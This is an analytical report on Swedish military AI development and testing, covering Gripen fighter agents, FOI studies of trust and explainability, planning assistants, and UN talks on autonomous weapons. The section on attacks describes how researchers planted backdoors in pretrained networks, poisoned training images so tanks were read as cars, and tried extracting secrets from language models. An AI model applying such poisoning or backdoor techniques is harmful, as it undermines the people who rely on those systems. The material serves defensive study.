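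Besides the safety pilot, the main safeguard is the aircraft's design. Saab keeps the Gripen E's mission software separate from the functions that keep it in the air, so engineers can change the agent without touching the flight controls. This limits what a faulty agent can do to the aircraft, but it does not stop the agent from flying into range of an enemy missile or recommending a shot at a friendly aircraft.

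Saab and Helsing called the flights a success, but the reports do not give the number of wins and losses or how often the pilot had to step in. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would keep winning against an AI-supported fighter. Three flights are too few to establish whether he is right. Even if all three went perfectly, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the system works on at least about 37% of flights. Saab also owns 5% of Helsing, so both companies gain from a favourable account.

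After the flights, the next steps depended on talks between Saab, Helsing and FMV. One possibility was a simulated fight between two Gripens with AI and two without. This would be a new kind of test, because the two agents would have to coordinate and could make the same mistake at the same time.

### Saab's agents and the word "ready"

On 30 October 2026 Saab told journalists that it had also developed its own agents and had flown them on a Gripen E for around two years. Their tasks included assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage from an attack. Peter Nilsson, who leads Saab's advanced programmes, said the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the only constraint was how fast FMV and the air force could absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years" (AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026)).

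Nilsson speaks for the supplier, and much of what he calls absorbing is approval. FMV has to check the agents against requirements, and the air force has to find out whether squadron pilots, who did not help develop them, use them well. Somebody has to set the approved operating conditions and accept the remaining risk. If an agent takes part in choosing targets, the weapons-review delegation must also review it. The range from a few months to nine years suggests that nobody yet knows how long this will take.

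Approval will also depend on which use comes first. Sällström (2026) reports in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* that Saab expects the technology to help pilots make tactical decisions or to steer uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones. A pilot can ignore a bad suggestion, but an uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, so it would need another safeguard to replace the one used in the test flights.

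Saab can now train agents much faster. Its new computing centre in Linköping, which it owns with Ericsson, AstraZeneca and others, can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time that used to allow 1,200. The cost of live flights has not fallen to match, and FMV still needs them to check the simulator's results. Saab wants to improve its agents continuously, so FMV may receive new versions faster than it can test them in flight.

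### Five billion kronor and development during operations

The government is adding money to this push. It has set aside five billion kronor for AI, cloud services and communications, which it divides as follows, according to Nordic Defence Sector:

| Purpose | Billion kronor |
|---|---|
| Command-and-control systems and AI models | about 2.5 |
| A Swedish cloud for sensitive data, with AI built in | about 1 |
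| 5G, satellite links, networks and encryption | 1.5 |

The published breakdown has no separate item for testing. Some of the money for command systems may go to testing, but a project under pressure can easily spend all of it on software and equipment.

The government hopes to bring new tools into use one to two years earlier and to cut the time between detecting an enemy and attacking from hours to minutes. Suppose an attack now takes two hours, of which staff spend 20 minutes checking the target. Better networks and automatic sorting of data could remove most of the other 100 minutes. But to cut the total to ten minutes, staff would have to check faster or check less. Testers should therefore measure both how quickly an order reaches the guns and how many wrong targets staff catch at the new pace.

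The Supreme Commander, Michael Claesson, wants units to develop methods and equipment during operations, instead of finishing a system before using it. He described this approach in an interview during the political festival Almedalen Week in 2026. He wants units held at readiness to take part, including in the NATO force that Sweden is to lead in Finland. He calls the matching way of buying "development procurement", in which companies work closely with users and improve a product step by step. The Armed Forces and FMV are also removing steps from the ordering process. Claesson did not mention AI or testing in the interview, which Nordic Defence Sector published.

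Loke, a counter-drone system that may not use machine learning, is an example of such development. Barton (2025) reports in *Swedish Air Force, FMV, and Saab fuse together 'Loke' C-UAS* that the air force, FMV and Saab created and tested it in 84 days, partly from existing systems. The air force then deployed it at Malbork air base in Poland between April and September 2025, where Swedish units helped protect allied facilities. According to Janes (2025), Saab and the Armed Forces were still developing the capability when it returned to Sweden.

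One advantage of Claesson's approach for learned systems is that units on operations produce the data developers lack, from real weather and radio interference, and can report faults within hours. But a unit guarding a base also has to rely on the system it is helping to improve. If engineers install a new detector every week, the crew's experience with earlier versions may mislead them about the current one.

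FMV could reduce this problem by running the new version alongside the approved one without letting it control anything. The crew would act on the old detector's alerts while a computer recorded what the new one would have reported. After a few weeks, testers could compare how the two handled the same birds, drones and snowfall, and the unit would switch only if the new version had missed no more than the old one. This method does not suit an agent that steers a Gripen, for the same reason that recordings do not, so Sweden will still need separate test flights for such agents.

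## What Swedish research says about trust in learned systems

A crew that keeps receiving new versions of a detector has to work out each time how far to rely on it. FOI researchers were studying what such reliance should depend on years before Centaur flew. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, which Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues wrote for NATO around 2018, describes what they saw as the most critical obstacles to military use of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The Swedish Armed Forces' research programme paid for the project.

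The obstacles were poor transparency, vulnerability to manipulation and a shortage of training data. Svenmarck and colleagues linked only transparency directly to trust. Military decisions carry high risks, so a commander wants to understand a recommendation before acting on it, and somebody has to analyse what could go wrong. Both are hard to do with a network that has hundreds of thousands of parameters. The other two obstacles affect whether a system deserves trust. A commander would be wrong to trust a network, even one with convincing explanations, if an enemy can change its output by invisibly altering the input or if it has seen too few examples of a situation. Armed forces collect a lot of data, but mostly to debrief units and reconstruct events, so it may not suit training a network.

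The FOI researchers also noted that "trust" is ambiguous. Drawing on work by Zachary Lipton, they wrote that a user's trust may reflect how well the system performs, how it compares with the user's own ability, or how comfortable the user feels with its recommendations. An officer can feel comfortable with a system that performs badly. Knowing a system's limits, which Lipton lists as a separate reason for wanting transparency, is closer to calibrated trust.

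Svenmarck and colleagues saw two ways to make a model transparent. Developers can choose a model simple enough to read, such as a list of if-then rules, and one such list estimates stroke risk about as well as other machine-learning methods. For images, where deep networks do much better than simple models, developers can instead add explanations to a deep network. Research on how people explain things suggests that a good explanation gives one or two causes and answers a question such as "why a tank and not a truck?" The FOI researchers warned that military requirements needed more analysis and that some kinds of transparency might not apply to them.

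### Tracing a detection back to the image

Sensitivity analysis can explain a detection by measuring how much the network's output would change if each part of the image changed slightly. However, it can highlight parts of an object that are not visible in the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this problem by considering both what is present in the image and how strongly the network responds to it.

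A tiny network with invented numbers shows the difference. It scores pictures for tanks using three features: a gun barrel, tracks and muddy ground. Each feature counts as 1 if visible and 0 if not. Neuron A adds 5 × barrel and 2 × tracks. Neuron B adds 1 × tracks and 7 × mud. The tank score is A plus half of B. In one picture, a bush hides the barrel but the tracks and mud are visible, so A is 2, B is 8 and the score is 6.

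Relevance propagation starts from the score and works backwards. At each step, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the signal from input *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between that input and neuron *j*, and *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*. Neuron A contributed 2 of the 6 points, all from the tracks. Neuron B contributed the other 4, which split 1 to 7 between the tracks and the mud, giving 0.5 to the tracks and 3.5 to the mud.

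| Feature | Visible? | Sensitivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun barrel | No | 5 | 0 |
| Tracks | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Muddy ground | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Sensitivity analysis highlights the barrel, which isn't visible in this picture. Relevance propagation shows that more than half of the score came from the mud. A developer would suspect that the training pictures of tanks came mostly from muddy exercise areas. The remedy is to add pictures of tanks on dry roads and of mud without tanks, retrain the network, and check that the relevance has moved to the vehicle.

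In a real detector the inputs are pixels, and the result is a heat map laid over the image. The map is less useful to an operator than to a developer. A map that highlights the hull does not show whether the hull belongs to an enemy tank, a friendly one or a decoy, and the operator cannot retrain the network during an attack.

A later FOI report studied explanation methods for deep learning. According to its abstract, reproduced in We Count's catalogue entry *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the methods were useful mainly to developers, for finding bugs. The researchers wanted more evidence before concluding that explanations help users form an accurate picture of a system, help specialists develop tactics or help ensure that a system follows the law. This weakened the NATO paper's argument. Explanations can make a system more trustworthy by helping developers repair it, but they may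 not help an operator decide when to trust it.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from outside Sweden that compared language models with classical planning software. Whether the plans were correct had the largest effect on people's trust. Explanations made people better at judging plans but barely changed how much they trusted the planner. Letting the language model refine its plan showed some potential to raise trust, but did not make people significantly better at judging plans. A force that chose between these two features by asking users how much they trusted the system might well choose refinement and leave out the explanations that helped people judge plans.

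In *Data quality and analysts' role in AI enhanced C2*, a presentation on command and control, Bjurström, Schüler and colleagues from two Swedish universities and FOI accept that full transparency may be impossible. Instead, they want operators to know how valid a prediction is in the situation at hand, and whether the data behind it came from exercises, simulations, live sensors or a mixture. For example, a model might predict enemy movements from exercises in which Swedish officers played the enemy. A staff officer who knew this would have good reason to doubt the model when real enemy units behaved differently, even without understanding how the model works.

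### Attacks that undermine earned trust

FOI's work on attacks supports the NATO paper's concern about manipulation. Svenmarck and colleagues altered a photograph of a minivan so slightly that a person would not notice, and a leading image classifier then labelled it a Siberian husky. They cited other research showing that an attacker can sometimes do this without access to the network's inner workings. Developers can defend against such attacks, for example by adding manipulated pictures to the training data, but none of the defences the researchers reviewed fully solved the problem.

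At FOI, Brynielsson's *AI Security and Insecurity* (2019) presented transparency as one way to fight such attacks, with an explanation shown next to each label. If the label is "dog" but the explanation points to a car's wheels, an operator may become suspicious. The presentation still listed confidence in AI systems as an open research question. Explanations might also help an enemy who captured the equipment learn what the detector looks for. Svenmarck and colleagues advised limiting outside access to models and defence techniques until better defences exist, so a force would need to decide who may see the explanations.

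Because military data is scarce, the NATO paper suggested taking a network that someone else had trained on a large data set and adapting it with a small military one. This creates a further weakness, since whoever trained the original network may have hidden a backdoor in it. Svenmarck and colleagues described an experiment in which other researchers planted a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs. A system for Swedish signs built from that network became much less accurate when a particular sticker appeared on a sign.

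Seven FOI researchers later tried three ways of sabotaging learned systems, the Finnish electronics magazine ETN reported. In one, they manipulated training images so that the finished system mistook some tanks for cars. The attack worked because a saboteur can know roughly what kind of system the target is, and because anyone can download the large public image collections that developers use. The team also tested whether it could extract secret information from large language models. At the time, there were few signs of such attacks in practice, but the researchers expected them to become a problem as more organisations adopted AI.

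These attacks limit how much a crew can learn about a detector from its own experience. Six months of correct detections would justify trusting the detector in ordinary use, but an enemy who had planted a backdoor could wait to use it until the first day of a military attack.

### A planning assistant and 71 participants

On commission from the Armed Forces, FOI built a language-model assistant for tactical planning. It follows PUT, the Swedish method for planning under time pressure. Nordic Defence Sector reported that 71 people took part in FOI's two studies of the tool. One took place at the specialist officer training programme in Halmstad and the other during the Army Tactical Course at the Combat Arms School in Skövde. The researchers used surveys, observations and group interviews.

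Many officers had high expectations, and the tool met some of them. It was particularly useful for quickly searching and summarising long texts such as orders, manuals and regulations. Several participants also used it to test ideas. They found it hard to write good instructions for it, and many thought that checking its answers took too long. It also struggled to analyse maps and interpret images, which is a serious weakness because tactical plans depend so much on terrain.

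The complaint about checking is the most useful evidence about trust. It suggests that many participants did not simply accept what the tool wrote, which is encouraging. But an officer who finds checking too slow on a course may skip it in combat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner needs ten answers from the manuals and would take an hour to find them by hand, at six minutes each. The tool produces each answer in half a minute, but checking it takes five minutes, so a planner who checks everything saves only five minutes in total. Skipping the checks saves 55 minutes, but if one answer in ten is wrong, the plan will contain one error on average.

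A better design could remove much of this temptation. If the assistant showed the exact paragraph behind each answer and a check took one minute, the planner could finish all ten answers in 15 minutes, with every one checked. A planner who knew the tool was weak on terrain could also spend most of the checking time on those answers.

FOI concluded that language models can already support tactical planning, particularly at higher levels of command, where staffs handle more text. This is plausible, but both studies took place on courses, so the claim about higher levels is partly an extrapolation. FOI also called for further development, training and careful human oversight, and wanted AI to complement the planning process and leave decisions to people. It used commercial language models, which raised concerns about confidentiality and data security.

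Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, wants future tools to connect to a digital command system with data from battlefield sensors. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI highlights AI's opportunities and challenges* describes another FOI report, on models that combine text, images and sound. FOI considers these models promising for complex environments but still demanding to run. A tool that could read maps would help with more of the plan, but officers would also have to look for more kinds of error, such as a bridge in the wrong place or an hour-old sensor report.

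### Three planning teams at Comprehensive Shield

In June 2025, the Swedish Defence University and its Norwegian counterpart tested an AI decision-support system during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week staff exercise at the Kjevik base in Norway. The exercise is part of a Norwegian master's programme in which students play headquarters staff. The Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* explains that three teams planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's standard method without AI, another used that method with AI, and the third used AI with a method that combined systems thinking and design methodology.

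The researchers reported that AI could increase creativity, improve decision support and reduce mental workload. The team that combined the NATO method with AI used the tool continuously and felt that it gradually deepened their understanding of the problem. The design team used it less, mainly because its format did not fit their method.

Only the two teams that used the NATO method can be compared directly, and they differed in more than their access to AI. One may have had a better leader or more experienced planners, and with only one team in each condition, nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the tool. The design team also shows why the amount of use is a poor measure of trust, since a team can believe a tool's answers and still seldom use it because the tool suits a different way of working.

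Lower mental workload is equally ambiguous. The tool may have taken over tedious work and left the students more time to think, or they may have examined its suggestions less closely than they would a colleague's. Observers could distinguish these explanations by putting a few false facts into the tool's output and counting how many reached the finished plan.

The experiment did not disrupt the exercise, so the two universities could repeat it. With only one team using AI and one working without it each year, they would have five pairs to compare after five years. They could learn faster by having every team do some tasks with the tool and some without it, in random order, and grading the plans blind.

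### Two models for targeting

Peter Bovet Emanuel, a lieutenant colonel who took part in that research, had defended his doctoral thesis at the Swedish Defence University a month earlier. The university's *How AI can improve military decision support* describes the two models he developed for joint targeting.

One model uses a neural network to help search for enemy radars. It learned from satellite images how terrain affects radio signals, and it recommends places where a radar would work well so that intelligence staff can point their sensors there. The Swedish Defence University's *Innovative AI research about military decision support*, a 2023 interview, reports that the model takes seven minutes, compared with nine hours for traditional calculations. Bovet Emanuel developed it with Saab, which was applying for a patent.

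The figures measure only speed, but a staff could use the slower traditional calculation to check the network. It could let the network suggest sites and run the traditional calculation on the few that matter most. It could not check every result this way, because the network can complete about 77 analyses in the time one traditional calculation takes. The model also recommends good radar sites but does not predict which site an enemy will choose. An enemy who expects a search may choose a worse site on purpose, so a staff that sent every sensor to the recommended sites could miss the radar.

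The other model helps staffs choose targets when there are many options and too few weapons. It uses optimisation, in which a program searches for the best solution given the priorities and limits that people set. A commander can change the priorities. Bovet Emanuel adapted the model to IBM software. Users still have to decide when to rely on it, even though it is not mainly a learned system.

Bovet Emanuel says his research challenges the dominant view that people remain in control and make the final decisions. He expects decision-making to become a collaboration between people and machines. This could happen even if a commander approves every attack. For example, with three different weapons and ten possible targets, there are 720 ways to send each weapon to a different target. If the program presents only the best one, the commander can accept or reject it but has not compared it with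 the other 719. Whoever set the program's priorities has already made part of the decision, perhaps days earlier and without knowing which targets would appear.

This is an argument about how such tools could change command. The thesis project was not designed to measure how commanders behave. The Swedish Defence University's *Remedies within warfare practices*, the project plan, describes laboratory experiments in which two models solve two problems under specified conditions, and whose results would be "indicative". Bovet Emanuel also does not want to hand decisions entirely to machines. In the 2023 interview, he called AI a support for people and proposed that staffs, which already have legal advisers, also have AI advisers who understand where errors come from and can interpret recommendations.

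He also suggested that a commander who has to decide almost by intuition could use AI recommendations to validate the decision quickly. This is more likely to improve the decision if the commander writes down a choice before seeing the recommendation, because a disagreement can then prompt a second look. A commander who sees the recommendation first may adopt it without noticing, in which case their agreement with it is not evidence that the decision is sound.

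### What the studies measured and what the Armed Forces require

The published accounts of the planning assistant, Comprehensive Shield and the targeting models do not report how often officers accepted correct output or rejected wrong output. They therefore provide evidence about usefulness, workload and opinions, but very little about calibrated trust. The interviews did reveal that officers struggled to write instructions and that the tool did not suit a design method, which a count of accepted errors would not have shown.

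FOI could have measured calibrated trust with the same number of participants. If each of the 71 had met two planted errors, the researchers would have had 142 observations of whether a participant caught an error. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between each person's two results, that is equivalent to about 118 independent trials, enough to estimate the share of errors caught to within about nine percentage points. The test would also have needed some surprising answers that were correct.

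The Armed Forces have paid for some of this research, but they do not seem to have published a definition of trust in learned systems or a requirement that measures it. FMV could have put specific requirements into contracts that remain secret. In their plan for 2025–2035, the Armed Forces raise the same concerns as FOI about data and about how people work with such systems. The plan dates from December 2024, so neither Comprehensive Shield nor the finished thesis can have shaped it. The earlier FOI papers may have, but the overlap alone does not establish that, since many armed forces have the same concerns.

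The government has been more explicit about reliability, though in connection with intelligence work. In *Speech by Minister for Defence Pål Jonson at a High-Level Forum* (September 2024), Jonson said that intelligence services must produce reliable and correct information and that this requires strict control over data. He cited a Swedish professor whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as a Nobel laureate. He also asked whether AI can find rare, unexpected events or will only confirm a user's hypothesis. These concerns are sensible, but he did not turn them into a standard that a buyer could test systems against.

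FOI's results are enough to draft a first requirement for the planning assistant. The Armed Forces could demand that it show the source paragraph for every statement about a regulation and warn users when a question depends on a map it cannot read. They could also require a trial in which officers who did not help develop the tool catch, say, 80% of planted serious errors and accept 95% of correct answers within the time the PUT method allows.

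## The dispute over human control and international rules

Requiring officers to catch 80% of planted errors only makes sense if people should be checking the system. If a learned system does well enough in tests, an armed force may ask whether it can drop some of that checking. States have argued about this question for weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. They call the subject human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop what a system does, but they disagree about how much of each it requires.

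### Arguments for relying on test results

The easiest argument to accept for letting weapons fire without human approval is speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring approval would leave the ship undefended if a person couldn't give it in time. Even critics of autonomous weapons treat such defences as established practice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that militaries have used human-supervised defensive guns for years. But few weapons have to fire this quickly. If a munition circles for an hour looking for tanks, an operator has time to check an image of the target, as long as the radio link works.

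Jamming often cuts the link to the operator, and a weapon that needs approval then cannot attack. Critics reply that jamming also removes the person who could have noticed a mistake, just when enemy interference makes mistakes more likely. The compromise in Senator Schiff's bill would allow attacks only on targets already chosen, so it does not help against targets that appear after the link fails.

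The most serious argument for autonomous weapons is that they may make fewer errors than people. A ship's crew shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. If a weapon attacked the wrong target less often than a trained crew in the same conditions, requiring the crew would lead to more deaths. Russia's delegate made a version of this argument in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm that war does, according to the UN's machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate offered no test results.

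A lower error rate per attack can still mean more errors in total. Suppose a crew attacks 100 targets a day and 2% of the attacks are wrong, while autonomous weapons attack 1,000 and 1% are wrong. The weapons have half the error rate, but they make ten wrong attacks a day instead of two. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the other attacks achieve, which an accuracy test does not measure.

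To compare a weapon with a human crew properly, a force would have to test both on the same scenes under the same pressure, including scenes the weapon's developers had never seen. No state seems to have published such a comparison for a weapon that selects its own targets.

### Arguments that test results are not enough

Test results show how a weapon performs under test conditions, which differ from those in war. An earlier edition of the position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), lists hacking, false signals, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Supporters of autonomy can answer that people also face conditions they weren't trained for, and that a force can keep a weapon within its approved operating conditions. This answer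 is fairly good for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but weaker for a weapon used in a town, because a force can decide where its weapon goes but cannot control what the enemy does there.

The law of war addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a commander still decides to launch the weapon, and the ICRC agrees that a person always makes that decision. The disagreement is therefore about what the commander could know. If tests had shown that most attacks in a rear area would hit civilian vehicles, a commander who still launched the weapon there would clearly be to blame. If the weapon failed in a way that tests had not revealed, civilians might die without anyone having acted wrongly.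 This can also happen when a shell's fuse fails, but a fuse does not choose the target. Better testing reduces the number of such cases by giving commanders more information, but it cannot prevent them all.

Some opponents object on grounds of dignity. They hold that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person because sensor readings match a profile, even if the machine never makes a mistake, so no test result can answer the objection. Supporters of autonomy reply that artillery also kills people nobody has looked at, and that people in danger may care more about surviving than about who makes the decision. Opponents answer that a gunner at least decided to fire at that place, knowing what the shell would do. The dignity argument more clearly supports a ban on weapons that target people than a ban on weapons that target missiles. Weapons that target tanks are a hard case because they aim at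 an object but kill the crew inside.

Two opposing forces of autonomous weapons could react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening. Each side can test its own weapons, but not against the enemy's software, so how the two sides' weapons interact may remain untested until a crisis. People also escalate out of fear or confusion, and a machine can at least follow a rule to wait. Testers could simulate many opponents and count how often a weapon fires first or keeps firing after the other side has stopped. The results would depend on how well the testers guessed the enemy's behaviour.

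Better tests could partly settle the factual questions behind the arguments from unpredictability and escalation. The argument from dignity does not depend on error rates, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use the weapon.

### Three meanings of human control

People who call for human control may have quite different arrangements in mind.

| Meaning | Main weakness | Evidence that would test it |
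|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | The person may approve out of habit or see too little | Share of wrong targets that real crews reject at a realistic pace |
| A person limits targets, place and time beforehand | The area may change after launch | How often the weapon breaks its limits, and how quickly civilians move into the area |
| A person supervises and can stop the weapon | The link may fail or the warning may come too late | Share of wrong attacks that supervisors stop before impact |

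Requiring operators to approve each attack is in principle the strictest of these, but it does little to prevent mistaken attacks if operators reject only one wrong target in five.

To set limits beforehand, a force needs data about the area as well as the weapon. Suppose reconnaissance finds no civilian vehicles in an area, but they arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours is 1 − exp(−*λt*). If one vehicle arrives every two hours on average, the chance is 22% after half an hour and 86% after four hours. The same weapon could therefore be under reasonable control on a short flight but very little on a long one. A larger area has the same effect as a longer flight, since more vehicles will enter it.

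A supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if several things go right in turn. Suppose the link works during 70% of wrong attacks, a supervisor with a working link notices 60% of them, and 80% of the resulting stop commands arrive in time. The supervisor then stops 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%, of wrong attacks. If a better display helped the supervisor notice 90% instead of 60%, the total would rise to only about 50%, because the unreliable link would still limit it. A test that checks only whether the stop button works would miss most of these failures.

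A force can combine three checks: an operator might approve the first target, software might keep the weapon within a small area, and a supervisor might watch for changes. Combining them helps most if the checks fail for different reasons. If jamming both hides the weapon's position and cuts the supervisor's link, the area limit and the supervision may fail together.

### Vasankari's paradox

Lauri Vasankari, a former Finnish naval officer who now works on AI, describes a "reliability-oversight paradox" in autonomous systems. In the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning* (University of Turku, 2026), Vasankari proposes that people should support such systems rather than only oversee them.

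The two rates from the tests of operators, *a* for right recommendations accepted and *r* for wrong ones rejected, show the tension between reliability and oversight. Human review reduces the number of mistakes only while the system's accuracy is below

*r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* at 98% and *r* at 20%, the limit is about 91%. Operators who rejected 60% of wrong recommendations would raise it to about 97%. As a system improves, its operators therefore have to get better at finding errors to be useful, but they have fewer errors to practise on.

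This does not prove that a force should remove the operators, because the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the force considers an attack on the wrong target ten times as serious as a missed attack on the right one, *r* in the formula becomes 10*r*, and even the operators who reject only 20% of wrong recommendations are useful until the system is about 99% accurate. The choice of ten is a moral judgement, so testers can't derive it from their results.

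"Support" could mean giving the person work that the machine does badly. With the loitering munition, for example, the recogniser may be better than the operator at confirming hull shapes, so the operator could leave that to the machine and watch for refugees on the road, a local ceasefire or a crew trying to surrender. Vasankari also wants operators to be able to give feedback and label data, which would help engineers correct the system's mistakes.

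A person who supports a machine may have no authority over it. An operator whose information about refugees has no effect on the munition has less control than one who can reject the target. Support would therefore have to include the power to stop an attack. Vasankari bases the proposal on ethical analysis, so it still needs an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign crews to approve targets or to supply context, give both groups the same planted errors, and count how many wrong attacks each group prevents.

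### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty with two levels, often called the two-tier approach. States would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover two kinds:

- unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
- weapons designed or used to target people directly.

For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. Forces could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

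The ICRC's main reason is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. A commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and time it is active. This is feasible if the weapon is active for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but barely feasible if it is active for a day in a city.

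Under the first ban, testing could help decide whether a weapon is legal. A recogniser might pass if tests have shown what errors it makes in every approved condition, and fail without those tests. The ban's scope largely depends on how "explain" is interpreted. If engineers have to trace each detection through the network's weights, the ban could cover most weapons that use deep learning. If users only need to know what makes the weapon fire and when it tends to be wrong, many of these weapons could pass. The ICRC mentions weapons that go on learning after activation as an example of the problem, and freezing the weights would prevent such learning.

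The ICRC wants the second ban partly because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains legal protection at once, and a sensor may not recognise the change. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This would rule out automatic guns that guard a base by shooting at intruders, which the American directive allows if senior officials approve them.

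The working paper also proposes that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops but may lose that status before the weapon arrives, whereas a tank remains a military objective. This is a sensible limit for a recogniser, which can be trained to identify a bus but not to tell who is on board. It would also prevent forces from using autonomous weapons against many real targets, including a requisitioned civilian truck full of ammunition.

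The ICRC cites the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines as precedents. The landmine ban is a mixed example. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left that treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that states may want a banned weapon back when they expect a war.

### What states want

Russia says that existing law already applies fully to these weapons and that it sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. At the September meeting, it called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Without a common standard, other states could not show that Russia's form of control was inadequate.

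The United States also opposes new binding rules for now but has put more effort into voluntary ones. In 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK in proposing principles and good practices, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. At the November 2026 conference, it again favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This position is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which bans no type of weapon.

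China told the September meeting that it supported further development of rules within the existing UN convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a manufacturer could avoid a ban by adding an off switch.

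Sweden has supported the two-tier approach. In 2022, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain proposed that states outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The word "completely" makes the proposed ban much narrower than the ICRC's. If Sweden armed its drone swarm and a commander chose the area and the type of target, the proposal would probably regulate the swarm rather than ban it. Sweden was also one of eleven states behind a 2025 paper on the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

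The states that want a treaty have made the most specific proposals. In 2023, fourteen delegations, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft protocol, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. At the 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking binding rules. Austria argued in September that differing national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another mandate just to discuss the subject would settle nothing. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, and being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than accepting any particular ban.

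### From a draft text to the November 2026 conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible "instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding.

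The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, the draft says states should limit targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and that someone can deactivate it in time. These measures do not require a person to approve each attack.

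Under the draft, states should also test and evaluate the weapons, including through realistic simulations, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft specifies no error rate or number of trials and does not require independent testers, so a state could run a few simulations and say that it had complied. By July 2026 the text had become more demanding. According to the ICRC, it called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. This wording still leaves each state to decide what is adequate.

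In the last week of talks, the chair removed a paragraph asking states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also a machine-made transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but Austria complained that a few delegations had caused last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. The chair said the final version still covers human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability.

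The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night, the supporters made one concession after another. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning both phrases had been removed.

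The parties agreed instead that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide later whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue it elsewhere.

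Both assessments have some basis. The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, and they start from elements that every party agreed on in September. But Russia and the United States can still block any binding result. Under this outcome, armed forces have no new duty to test anything until 2029 at the earliest, unless they adopt rules of their own.

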